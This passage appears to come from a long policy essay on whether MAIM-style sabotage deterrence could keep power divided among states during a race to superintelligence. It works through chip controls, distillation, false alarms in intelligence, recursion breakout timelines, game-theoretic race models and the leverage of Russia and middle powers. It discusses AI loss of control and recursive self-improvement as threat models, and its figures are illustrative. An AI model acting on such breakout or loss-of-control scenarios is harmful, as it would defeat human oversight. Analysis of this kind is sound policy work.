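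Another laboratory, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at preventing it. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also reports that the US government and American laboratories are clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

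In January 2026, however, the American government loosened its rules for some chips sold directly to China, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials had previously refused such exports by default and would now consider them case by case, under strict conditions. A trailing state whose growth depends on its rival's licensing decisions cannot count on a stable share, even in years when the rules are loose.

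The gap between open-weight and proprietary models was still small when the November rule arrived. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best proprietary ones. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they could complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. On those trends, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

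Both estimates describe models that developers trained before the new rule could have had much effect. They also compare open with closed models rather than China with the United States, and they leave out unreleased models, which makes the American frontier look closer than it is. A country could trail by three months in model quality and by much more in economic power, because output also depends on how many copies of a model it can run. Running more copies takes more chips, and a country can copy an algorithm far more easily than it can acquire a million chips.

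### Why the drift might stay mild

A trailing state can keep its share of power by following the leading state at a constant delay, even if it doesn't match the leader's inventions. If two otherwise equal economies grow by 20% a year and one is always three months behind, its output stays about 4% smaller. Close imitation of the kind that Raschka measures could therefore preserve the division of power while growth stayed at familiar rates. If both economies doubled every month, the same three-month delay would leave the follower with one-eighth of the leader's output.

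Imitation also tends to get easier as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Suppose the trailing state in the 60–40 example grows at 10% at first, and its growth rate rises by ten percentage points each time the ratio of the leading state's output to its own doubles. Once the leading state's output is three times as large, both states grow at 20%, and the trailing state's share settles at 25%. If each doubling adds only five points, its share settles at about 14%. In both cases, copying stops the decline but does not restore the original 40%.

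Sabotage deterrence should make theft easier, since the weak security that lets a rival sabotage a project often lets it steal from the project too. A state that can get into a laboratory's systems to corrupt a training run can probably copy the finished model instead, and gain more by doing so. While projects remain exposed, the leading state will find it hard to keep a large lead in model quality. If it secures its projects, its rival may no longer be able to sabotage them or keep up by stealing its models.

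Distillation is already becoming more difficult without any such hardening. A company can stop a rival from harvesting its model's answers by monitoring how customers use the model, which violates none of MAIM's proposed limits. Chip controls do not violate them either. The leading state can therefore block some of the main routes to imitation while leaving its data centres as vulnerable as MAIM requires.

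### If superintelligence arrives gradually

RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), doubts that anyone will make the sudden leap that MAIM is designed to prevent. He argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than many people expect, and will arrive unevenly. Fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are so complex that even great intelligence may not have predictable effects there, and in other fields, companies will need years to test discoveries and manufacture products. He therefore thinks there will be no single moment when one state can impose its will on everyone else.

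Mazarr adds that neither government seemed to expect such a moment. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts, by most reports, saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr would replace MAIM with promises not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, continued investment, and above all resilience. Resilience includes dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which is the opposite of what MAIM recommends.

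Gradual and uneven progress makes a preventive war less likely, for the same reason that the trailing state's odds can fall peacefully if they fall a little each year. It may also help to keep power divided if each state leads in different fields. But if the same state is ahead in most of them, its many small advantages can add up to a large one. One state could therefore still gain a monopoly on power slowly, even though gradual progress rules out a sudden one. Mazarr's own advice reflects this, since he insists that the United States must not surrender a significant lead to anyone else. China could adopt the same policy, but at most one of them could end up with the lead.

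Gradual progress gives a trailing state time to respond. If its rival grows at 20% a year and it grows at 10%, its share takes about 11 years to fall from 40% to 20%. During that time it can invest, copy its rival and build a trading bloc. Its threat of sabotage would help to halt the decline only if it widened the red line to cover the data centres behind its rival's ordinary growth. It would then be threatening to attack a peaceful economy because of its success, and the leading state would have strong reason to harden those data centres or strike back.

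## Can a long standoff survive secrecy, error and the temptation to break out?

Even if AI projects stay open to sabotage and neither state outgrows the other, the standoff could collapse in any year. One government could misread its rival and start a war, or make a successful dash for superintelligence. To last for decades, the standoff has to avoid both outcomes every year.

If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The first three rows of the table use that formula, and in the others the risk changes over time. All the risks are invented, since nobody has a sound way to estimate the real ones.

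| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 5%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 72% | 62% | 60% |
| 5%, shrinking towards a floor of 1% | 69% | 53% | 40% |
| 1%, growing by a tenth each year | 85% | 36% | under 1% |

A standoff with a 2% risk of collapse each year has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the standoff has about a 60% chance of never collapsing, and most of the danger falls in the first two decades. A standoff that starts at 1% and gets riskier can be worse off after 25 years than one that starts at 5% and gets safer.

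For a standoff to preserve shares of power for generations, the risk would have to keep shrinking rather than level off above zero. In the fifth row, the part of the risk above 1% shrinks by a tenth each year but the last 1% is permanent, and the chance of lasting 50 years drops to 40%.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a much more modest goal. They want MAIM to hold only until states can move to a regime they can verify. Even if the risk of breakdown stays at 5% a year, a standoff has a 77% chance of lasting five years.

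Governments could not easily tell how much danger they were in. Suppose analysts begin by thinking that a 1% and a 5% yearly risk of collapse are equally likely. After ten years without a collapse, they should still put a 40% chance on the higher figure, because a standoff with a 5% yearly risk is more likely than not to last ten years.

### What rivals can see of each other

Much of the risk comes from how little each state knows about the other's work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two kinds of error. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless programme, and China might retaliate. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model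 architecture, allowing China to reach superintelligence unopposed.

Arnold expects such errors partly because states would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States.

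Spies who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too, which gives the rival good reason to respond with secrecy and disinformation. Arnold thinks China may find spying easier than the United States does, because American laboratories have weak security while Chinese ones have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. However, Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts somewhat.

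Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 support the worry about relying on visible signs. The company had stronger models than those it had released, so anyone who judged the American frontier by released models would have underestimated it. Outsiders had also usually overestimated the computing power behind its models, and an analyst who expects a frontier project to need a huge site may overlook a smaller one.

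Outsiders learned both facts because the company chose to publish them. People with only public information can miss a lot, but a foreign intelligence service with access to a poorly secured laboratory might already have known about the unreleased models.

The states involved may also find it hard to recognise the moment of danger. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the contest into four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it. It warns that the phases could blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. Its recommendations include talks with China about AGI and a scenario exercise on how to block a Chinese AGI project. A Chinese analyst who read both could reasonably be unsure which one Washington would act on.

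### How often an alarm would be false

If breakouts are rare, even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival attempts a breakout in 2% of years, and the watching state detects 90% of attempts but raises a false alarm in 4% of the other years. It then has a true alarm in 1.8% of all years and a false one in 3.9%, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

The state might still attack. In the earlier worked case, a trailing state attacks if it sees more than a 27% risk that its chance of winning a war is about to fall from 40% to 5%. Here an alarm has a 31% chance of being real, which is above the threshold. A government could therefore weigh the evidence correctly and still attack harmless projects more often than dangerous ones.

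If the state acted only when it saw two independent signs, each with the error rates above, false alarms would fall from 3.9% of years to about 0.16%. However, it would miss 19% of real breakouts instead of 10%.

The signs have to be independent, though. A nationwide cloud service would show up in chip purchases, construction and electricity use, so counting all three adds little to counting one. Evidence about algorithms, or about what a rival's scientists are doing, would add more. That is a good reason to follow Arnold's advice to track a wider range of signs, even though the additional signs are harder to measure than chips.

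A mistaken attack need not end the standoff, since corrupting a harmless training run might cause only a diplomatic crisis. If false alarms led to mistaken attacks in 3.9% of years, and a quarter of those attacks led to war, the standoff would have about a 1% chance of collapsing each year.

### The warning of a hair trigger

Days after the MAIM proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr recalled in 2026 that the three RAND analysts thought neither side would know when the other's project had reached the critical moment, so each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misreadings would be very likely.

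States face pressure to strike early because a rival that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably block the attack. A state that waits for better information may therefore lose the ability to act on it. Arnold describes how this pressure could grow. Each government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks a breakout is close, so each reasons that it had better attack first, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

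Rehman and colleagues also doubt that MAIM's threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the warning about a hair trigger, since states should not be nervous about a threat they don't believe.

Both views can be right if the threat's credibility changes with circumstances. In a quiet year, the leading state may doubt that its rival would start a war over a training run, and continue. In a crisis, a rival that expects to lose everything may become willing to strike before the leading state notices the change. The threat would then fail to prevent the race but could still lead to war. The case for MAIM's lower rungs is that a rival can use them early to correct the leading state's impression of its willingness to act. A limited cyberattack, for example,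 doesn't require the ability to hit hundreds of sites.

### The short step from permitted work to breakout

A breakout could begin with little outward change, because AI-assisted research and a fully autonomous recursion can use the same chips, buildings and models. They differ mainly in how much of the work people still direct. Rivals can respond only if the recursion takes longer than they need to notice it, decide what to do and carry out an attack.

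Abecassis thinks a recursion might take days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of research away at today's human pace, and a rival needs four months to respond.

| Speed of AI research compared with people | Length of the recursion | Rival's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months to spare |
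| 30 times | 4 months | none |
| 100 times | 5 weeks | almost 3 months too late |

Permitted progress shortens the warning in two ways. It produces AIs that could carry out a recursion faster, and it leaves less work for the recursion to do. If ordinary research has already done half of the ten years' work, a tenfold speedup leaves the rival two months to spare instead of eight. With a red line at recursion, the danger of a breakout therefore grows each year, as in the last row of the first table, unless rivals also get quicker at detecting and stopping one.

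A failed breakout can be dangerous too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government crash programme for superintelligence to typically end in extreme escalation. In one of their scenarios, an American project outpaces China, escapes sabotage and keeps control of recursive AI development, but never achieves superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The United States would have frightened its rivals as much as if it had succeeded, without gaining the means to protect itself from them.

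If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, no such sprint is possible and this part of the risk largely disappears. But a government that believed a sprint was possible might still attempt one, or attack to prevent one.

### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers belong to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They expect MAIM's transparency measures, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, to make conflict less likely.

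*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is also fairly optimistic, arguing that governments could increase the visibility and the ability to sabotage that such a regime needs.

The claim that the dangers come from the race is convincing, because a secret, heavily hardened race would leave governments with even less information and no agreed way to signal alarm. It is less clear that MAIM reduces the total risk, because besides changing what governments know, it would lead them to prepare attacks in advance and keep them ready. In the false-alarm example, transparency that halved false alarms would also halve mistaken attacks if governments remained equally likely to act on each alarm. But if having a prepared attack and a doctrine that justified it made them twice as likely to act, mistaken attacks would not fall at all.

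Visibility and the ability to sabotage can also work against each other. A state that discovers a rival's agents inside its laboratories cannot easily tell whether they are there to watch, steal or prepare an attack, so it may shut them all out. The transparency measures that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would avoid this problem if they let a rival check a project without access to the systems it would need to sabotage. The rival would then be less likely to raise false alarms, but would still need a separate means of attack.

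### When fear of disaster supports restraint

A government tempted to break out also has to consider that it might lose control of its AI. Two formal models lead to apparently opposite conclusions about whether this fear would hold it back.

In the first model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. One of the two always wins the race to build AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Whenever either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

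A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain, before the shared cost, is

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Mutual restraint is stable if *g* is less than *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, so that *g* is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
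|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | 6 | 4.4 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 7.6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If *c* is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and only 4.6 by accelerating, so restraint can last. The harm from a disaster only has to exceed the expected gain of 1.6 from speeding up, not the whole difference of 8 between winning and losing.

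Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even then. Both payoffs in the right-hand column include −*c*, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate does 1.6 better by accelerating too, however bad the disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to cooperate if it could rely on the other. It adds that the usual reasons for racing (superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and states put survival first) also imply that a race could lead to war between great powers.

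Under the same payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than *g*/*c*. That threshold is 53% when *c* is 3 and 10% when *c* is 16. A larger disaster therefore encourages restraint, as long as each country sees some chance that the other will hold back.

### Restraint when AGI seems close

Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in each of which AGI arrives with a fixed probability *h*. Until it arrives, the countries earn something from ordinary progress. Let *C* be what a country earns each round when both hold back, and *F* what it earns when it alone accelerates. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

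(*g* − *c*) × *h*/(1 − *h*) < *C* − *F*.

Suppose that *c* is 1, which was too small to support restraint in the single-round game, and that restraint earns 0.1 more per round. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 14%. Two countries could therefore cooperate while AGI seemed remote, then lose their reason to cooperate as it became more likely.

The result requires *C* to be larger than *F*, which is doubtful because faster development might well yield more in the meantime. In that case, restraint would require a larger *c* than in the single-round game.

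Countries that can react to each other can also support restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. Abraham and colleagues find that this can work if both countries do better under restraint than in a permanent race and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Each country must also notice when the other speeds up, so the threat depends on good intelligence gathering.

### Why the disaster drops out of Tan's model

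David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose current draft dates from May 2026, begins with the race already under way. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. Let *V* be the value of a safely deployed AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *p* the chance that it stays under control, and *D* the damage each state suffers if it does not. The loser gets a share *s* of the value. Going first is worth

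(1 − *s*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*,

and following is worth

*spV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a disaster would strike the follower as hard as the leader. It cancels when the two are set equal, which leaves the value at which a state is indifferent between leading and following:

*V*\* = *I* / ((1 − 2*s*)*p*).

Above *V*\*, each state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. Tan assumes the loser gets almost nothing, so *s* is about zero. With *I* at 10 and *p* at 0.5, *V*\* is then 20.

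If *V* is 60 and *D* is 100, going first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and following is worth −50. The state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a bigger loss if its rival deploys. It would expect a gain only if *V* were above 120. If *D* rises to 1,000, this break-even value rises to 1,020, but *V*\* stays at 20. Tan calls the range between *V*\* and the break-even value the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

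The prospect of a larger disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of staying under control and its rival's has only a 40% chance. By its estimate, letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster. With *D* at 100, avoiding that extra risk is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the state prefers to go first however little the AGI is worth. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would stop a race by itself.

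### Sharing the prize

Tan's formula suggests a remedy that would directly affect the division of power, which is to give the loser a larger share of AGI's value. If that share, *s*, is half, 1 − 2*s* is zero, and no value of AGI is high enough to make going first worthwhile. In the example with *D* at 100, a share of about 45% is enough to close the suicide region. The necessary share approaches one-half as the damage grows.

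However, a promise to share the prize faces the commitment problem, because a winner that dominated every field could break it and keep everything. Tan also proposes that a state forfeit a large deposit if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification. To make the state weigh the damage to both countries, the deposit would have to equal 2*D*, which Tan admits is impossible if *D* is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise *V*\*.

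The loser's share might not be zero even without a treaty. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes be too costly or unworkable. If the loser kept a quarter of the value, *V*\* in the example would double to 40. Governments' beliefs about *s* matter as much as its true value. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

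### What sabotage would change

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they start at different points. As Tan explains, Abraham and colleagues examine the choice before a race begins, when each country can still hope the other will hold back, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. This in effect sets the chance of the rival's restraint to zero, and then no disaster is large enough to justify holding back. The size of the disaster also stops mattering in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival accelerates.

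Tan's model does not include sabotage, so it cannot show that MAIM would fail. To add a simple form of sabotage, suppose that each state can stop the other's deployment four times out of five, which also prevents any disaster, and that a blocked attempt to deploy still costs 10. If the race continues regardless, the damage still cancels out, but *V*\* rises from 20 to 100 because a state now bears the full cost for a one-in-five chance of deploying.

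If the threat of sabotage also persuades the rival to hold back, a state compares deployment with continued peace, which is worth zero in this example. Deployment is then the better choice only if *V* exceeds 200, and this threshold rises with *D*. By making restraint mutual, sabotage deterrence can make the fear of disaster affect the decision again, but only if it is reliable. If sabotage worked only one time in five and the race continued, *V*\* would be just 25.

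Root's model of the United States and China does include sabotage, and its results are less encouraging. In the simplest version, the economy grows fastest when both states cooperate, but sabotage is each state's best policy whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the rivalry less stable, whereas repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. Before Root adds shared catastrophic risks, the two states end up routinely attacking each other's programmes, which is closer to a precarious standoff than to successful deterrence.

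Tan also examines what would happen if each state could reliably monitor the other. While monitoring showed that a rival was years from AGI, the leading state could take its time over safety. Once monitoring showed that a rival was about to succeed, the slower state might rush out an unsafe AI to avoid losing everything. The transparency that MAIM's advocates recommend could therefore lower the risk for most of a standoff and raise it near the end. If the slower state could still sabotage its rival's project then, it could do that instead of deploying an AI it could not control.

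## Does the power to sabotage give smaller states a share?

Most of the debate about MAIM concerns the United States and China, but other governments could attack AI projects too. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival finds the risk unacceptable. If so, a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, could stop the strongest AI power from gaining a decisive advantage.

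The power to sabotage is a power to block, which is different from having a share of the wealth and military strength that AI produces. Russia's veto in the UN Security Council lets it stop a resolution but brings it no income. If smaller states could trade their blocking power for chips, AI services or money, a lasting division of power might include many of them. Otherwise, two countries could hold nearly all the world's AI capacity while several others could only obstruct them.

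### When blocking power is worth paying for

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the leading state, and a smaller rival will lose 20 if it succeeds. The rival has a 50% chance of stopping the project by sabotage and expects to lose 6 from retaliation. An attack saves the rival 10 on average, for a net gain of 4, so its threat is credible. If it expected to lose 12 from retaliation, or its chance of success were only 20%, the rival would be worse off attacking, and the leading state could ignore the threat.

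The leading state would lose 50 on average from an attack, so it has good reason to pay the rival to hold back. Paying in advance does not work, because a rival that already has the money still gains 4 by attacking. A stake that pays out only if the project succeeds works better, because the rival then prefers to leave the project alone if its stake is worth at least 8. With a stake of 8, the rival is still 12 worse off than if the project had never existed. It might bargain for more, since the leading state gains from any stake below 50.

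The rival also has to believe that it will receive its stake. A state that has achieved superintelligence and can block further attacks may keep everything, which is the commitment problem again. The rival can therefore most easily trade its power to sabotage for benefits that arrive continually, such as yearly deliveries of chips, while the project remains open to attack. If the deliveries stop, it can resume the sabotage. It couldn't enforce a promised share of the proceeds from a single rapid push to superintelligence this way.

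Secrecy makes the exchange harder. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, but a leading state cannot bargain with an attacker it cannot identify. A government that wants concessions has to reveal, at least privately, that it can attack. The leading state then knows whom to retaliate against, and perhaps which weakness to repair.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a leading state to allow inspections of its AI project. The state would give up less by allowing inspections than by sharing the project's output, and inspections may help it avoid being attacked by mistake. A smaller state would then know more about the project without getting any of what it produces.

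### Russia's position

Delaney thinks Russia has a motive for sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russia also has less to fear than China from retaliation in kind, since it has no leading AI project to lose. A victim would have to respond in another way, such as with sanctions or force, and Russia's nuclear arsenal makes force very dangerous.

The same weakness in AI leaves Russia with little to offer in negotiations. China could limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown, but Russia has no comparable programme. It could offer concessions outside AI, such as limits on its nuclear forces. Within AI, it can offer little except to stop attacking, and Washington might regard a deal on those terms as giving in to extortion.

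Stealing a model would not easily solve the problem either. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing with the United States even if both had the same models. A country with fewer chips than China would have even more trouble competing. It might use a stolen model for selected military or intelligence work, but it could not run enough copies to gain much of the world's output.

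Better security at the leading projects could end Russia's hopes of sabotage and theft, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia might then prefer preventive war. In the example, if the chance of successful sabotage falls from 50% to 20%, the threat is no longer credible and the leading state has no reason to offer a stake. The smaller state must then accept its loss of 20 or do something more drastic.

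War would be a poor choice for a government that expected to lose 40 by fighting, but it might look better to one that expected to lose everything otherwise. So whether Russia would fight depends on whether its leaders expect relative decline or subjugation. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to end any major power's vulnerability to nuclear attack, Russia's arsenal would still protect it from conquest, and its leaders would have less reason to start a war over a shrinking share.

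### Allies and middle powers

Most countries have neither frontier AI nor strong means of sabotage. Even a close ally of the leading state might fear an intelligence recursion, but if it attacked the leading state's project, it would risk losing that state's military protection and trade. Most allies probably wouldn't take that risk, so the leading state can discount the threat of sabotage from them.

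Some smaller states have another kind of leverage because the leading states need their products. Taiwan manufactures nearly all high-end AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Withholding these goods could delay an AI project much as sabotage could. Supplying them earns money, so these countries already get a share of the benefits without having to threaten anyone.

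The leading states have reason to end this dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make high-end chips at home, partly to avoid the risks around Taiwan. The competitiveness part of their plan would therefore weaken some smaller partners that now have a secure place in the AI economy.

Countries that buy chips are in a weaker position than those that make them. To stop smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that can report their location and shut down in unauthorised places, and that might also need regular authorisation from the provider to keep working. A middle power could fill a large data centre with such chips and still depend on a foreign supplier's permission to use them. Export controls already give the United States some of this power at the point of sale, since suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide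 significant computing power to Chinese companies.

These countries may still become much richer by using AI if technology spreads through trade, as Davidson expects. Any share they gained this way would depend little on their power to sabotage.

### Can any rival stop a project?

The claim that a project will fail if any rival objects holds only if each rival can do enough damage alone and is willing to act. A rival may not be willing, because it would also be protected if another state stopped the dangerous project. Suppose sabotage always works, the attacker loses 3 by carrying it out, and every watching state, including the attacker, avoids a loss of 10. Each state would attack if it were the only one watching, but if others were watching too, it would prefer that one of them attacked.

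Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In its standard solution, each state acts just often enough that the others are indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that no state acts is then 9% with two watching states and 22% with five. The states could avoid this risk by agreeing on who should act, but the designated state would bear all the danger and might want compensation from the others.

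If every rival is willing and able to attack, the most nervous one sets the limit. Suppose four states would tolerate a tenfold acceleration of AI research and a fifth would tolerate only a doubling. The leading state must stay within the lower limit, satisfy the fifth state in some other way, or accept an attack. This gives the fifth state bargaining power and every state a reason to exaggerate its fears.

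Mistakes also become more likely as more states keep watch. The table assumes that each state has a 3% chance a year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, and that these errors are independent.

| Watching states | At least one mistaken attack in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 26% |
| 2 | 6% | 46% |
| 3 | 9% | 60% |
| 5 | 14% | 78% |

If a quarter of mistaken attacks led to war, a standoff with one watching state would have an 83% chance of avoiding such a war for 25 years. With five watching states, the chance would fall to 39%. These figures assume that states make errors independently, but they might not, since several governments could rely on the same leaked document or satellite pictures. Mistaken attacks would then happen in fewer years, but several states might attack at once.

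Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable a project together. If at least two of the five states had to make the same mistake before anyone could act, the yearly risk would fall from 14% to under 1%, again assuming independent errors. But a state that needs a partner's consent can no longer veto a project alone. The leading states would have good reason to want such a rule, while a state like Russia would give up most of its leverage.

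### Whether two powers are safer than many

Scholars have long disagreed about how many powers are best for peace. Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman sets out their two main reasons. When there are many powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another, so hostility is less likely to harden. Each state must also divide its attention among more rivals, which makes an escalating arms race with any one of them less likely.

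Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought divided attention would lead to miscalculation instead. He saw the Cold War as evidence that two powers are safer than several. The United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, and each was strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

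Waltz's argument about attention suits sabotage deterrence better, because deterrence of this kind works only if states watch each other closely. With five equal powers, each could spend only a quarter as much effort watching each rival as it would spend on a single opponent. That might calm the rivalry, but analysts would be more likely to miss a breakout or misunderstand a harmless project. In Deutsch and Singer's model, even a world of many powers eventually destroys itself, although a system of two tight blocs is much less stable.

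Wayman partly reconciles the two sides by distinguishing how capability is distributed from how states are allied. In data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the capability. A division into two hostile alliances was associated with more war in the twentieth century, but apparently not in the nineteenth. These correlations come from a small number of great powers, so they offer only weak guidance about AI.

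Wayman's findings suggest that two dominant powers would be less dangerous if the rest of the world did not split into two camps. Wayman places Europe in the early 1970s in this category. The equivalent for AI would be a world in which the United States and China held most of the computing power while many countries kept good relations with both. Those countries could mediate disputes and host talks on neutral ground, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. A middle power might gain more influence this way than by developing a weak capacity for sabotage.

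*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* notes that many scholars already count three great powers (China, Russia and the United States) and argues that a system of three may have features of its own. Russia belongs in that group because of its wider military power, particularly its nuclear arsenal, as its position in AI would not qualify it.

### Coalition partners and saboteurs

A weak state can survive among stronger ones if they need it, as Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook showed in a 1986 model of the balance of power. In the model, a coalition with more than half of the world's resources wins and can take everything from the other states. A state is "essential" if adding it would turn some losing coalition into a winning one, and essential states can avoid elimination.

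Suppose three states have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources. None has more than half of the 300 total, but any two together do. The two largest could destroy the smallest and end up with 150 each. To prevent this, the smallest can give 30 units to the largest, which then has 150 without fighting. The largest cannot gain more without the middle state's help, and the middle state will not help because the largest could take everything once it had more than half. All three states survive, but the smallest loses over a third of its resources, so the system has survival stability but not share stability.

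Whether a state is essential depends on how resources are distributed among all the states. If three states have 145, 145 and 10 units, the smallest is essential because either of the others could win by adding its 10 units. If four states have 100, 100, 80 and 20 units, the smallest is not essential because it cannot turn any losing coalition into a winning one. The others can safely divide its resources, even though it has twice as much as the smallest state in the first example.

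Sabotage capacity does not simply add up across states. If three states each have a 50% chance of stopping a project and their attempts are independent, their combined chance is 87.5%, and the third state raises it by only 12.5 percentage points, from 75%. If all three planned to exploit the same flaw, their combined chance would be no better than that of one state, and repairing the flaw would block them all. Wayman notes that even the ordinary capabilities of allies may not simply add together.

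In Niou and Ordeshook's model, larger states preserve an essential partner because it can help them win, but a saboteur can only stop another state from winning. The leading state may pay a saboteur not to attack, but it would be better off if the saboteur lost the ability to attack. Improving security may also be cheaper than paying, especially if there are several saboteurs.

Suppose a project worth 100 faces three independent saboteurs, each with a 50% chance of stopping it. Buying off the first raises the project's chance of success from 12.5% to 25%, which is worth 12.5 to the leading state. Buying off the last raises it from 50% to 100%, which is worth 50. Each saboteur therefore wants to settle last. If all three hold out for 50, they demand 150 in total, but removing the whole danger is worth only 87.5. Security that removed it for 60 would cost the leading state less, and the saboteurs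 would get nothing.

A state capable of sabotage has more to offer if it can help one leading power against the other. In the earlier example of a 12-month gap, sabotage that cut the leading state's progress by a quarter was enough to produce a tie. Russia could offer to sabotage American projects for China in return for chips or access to Chinese models. But it would risk helping China move ahead and become a new dominant neighbour. Russia would do better to keep the two powers level, so that both had a reason to seek its help. It would then be something like an essential partner, but only while its attacks still worked.

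### Two powers and several blockers

A sabotage standoff would therefore probably divide most AI capacity between two powers, with several other states able to interfere. Sabotage can lower a leading state's output, but it does not give other states data centres. Suppliers of scarce equipment could hold substantial shares, and Russia might receive some payment for restraint. For many states to have more equal shares, they would need to build their own computing power or reach a binding agreement that made one superintelligence accountable to several governments.

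The number of states able to block a leader through sabotage would probably also fall over time. A leading state with better models can repair many of its software flaws before weaker rivals find them, so the states with the weakest AI would probably be the first to lose their openings for cyberattack. These states also have the least chance of gaining a share of power in any other way. Those that could still threaten physical attacks would have to rely on the most dangerous part of the escalation ladder.

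## What nuclear deterrence preserves and what it does not

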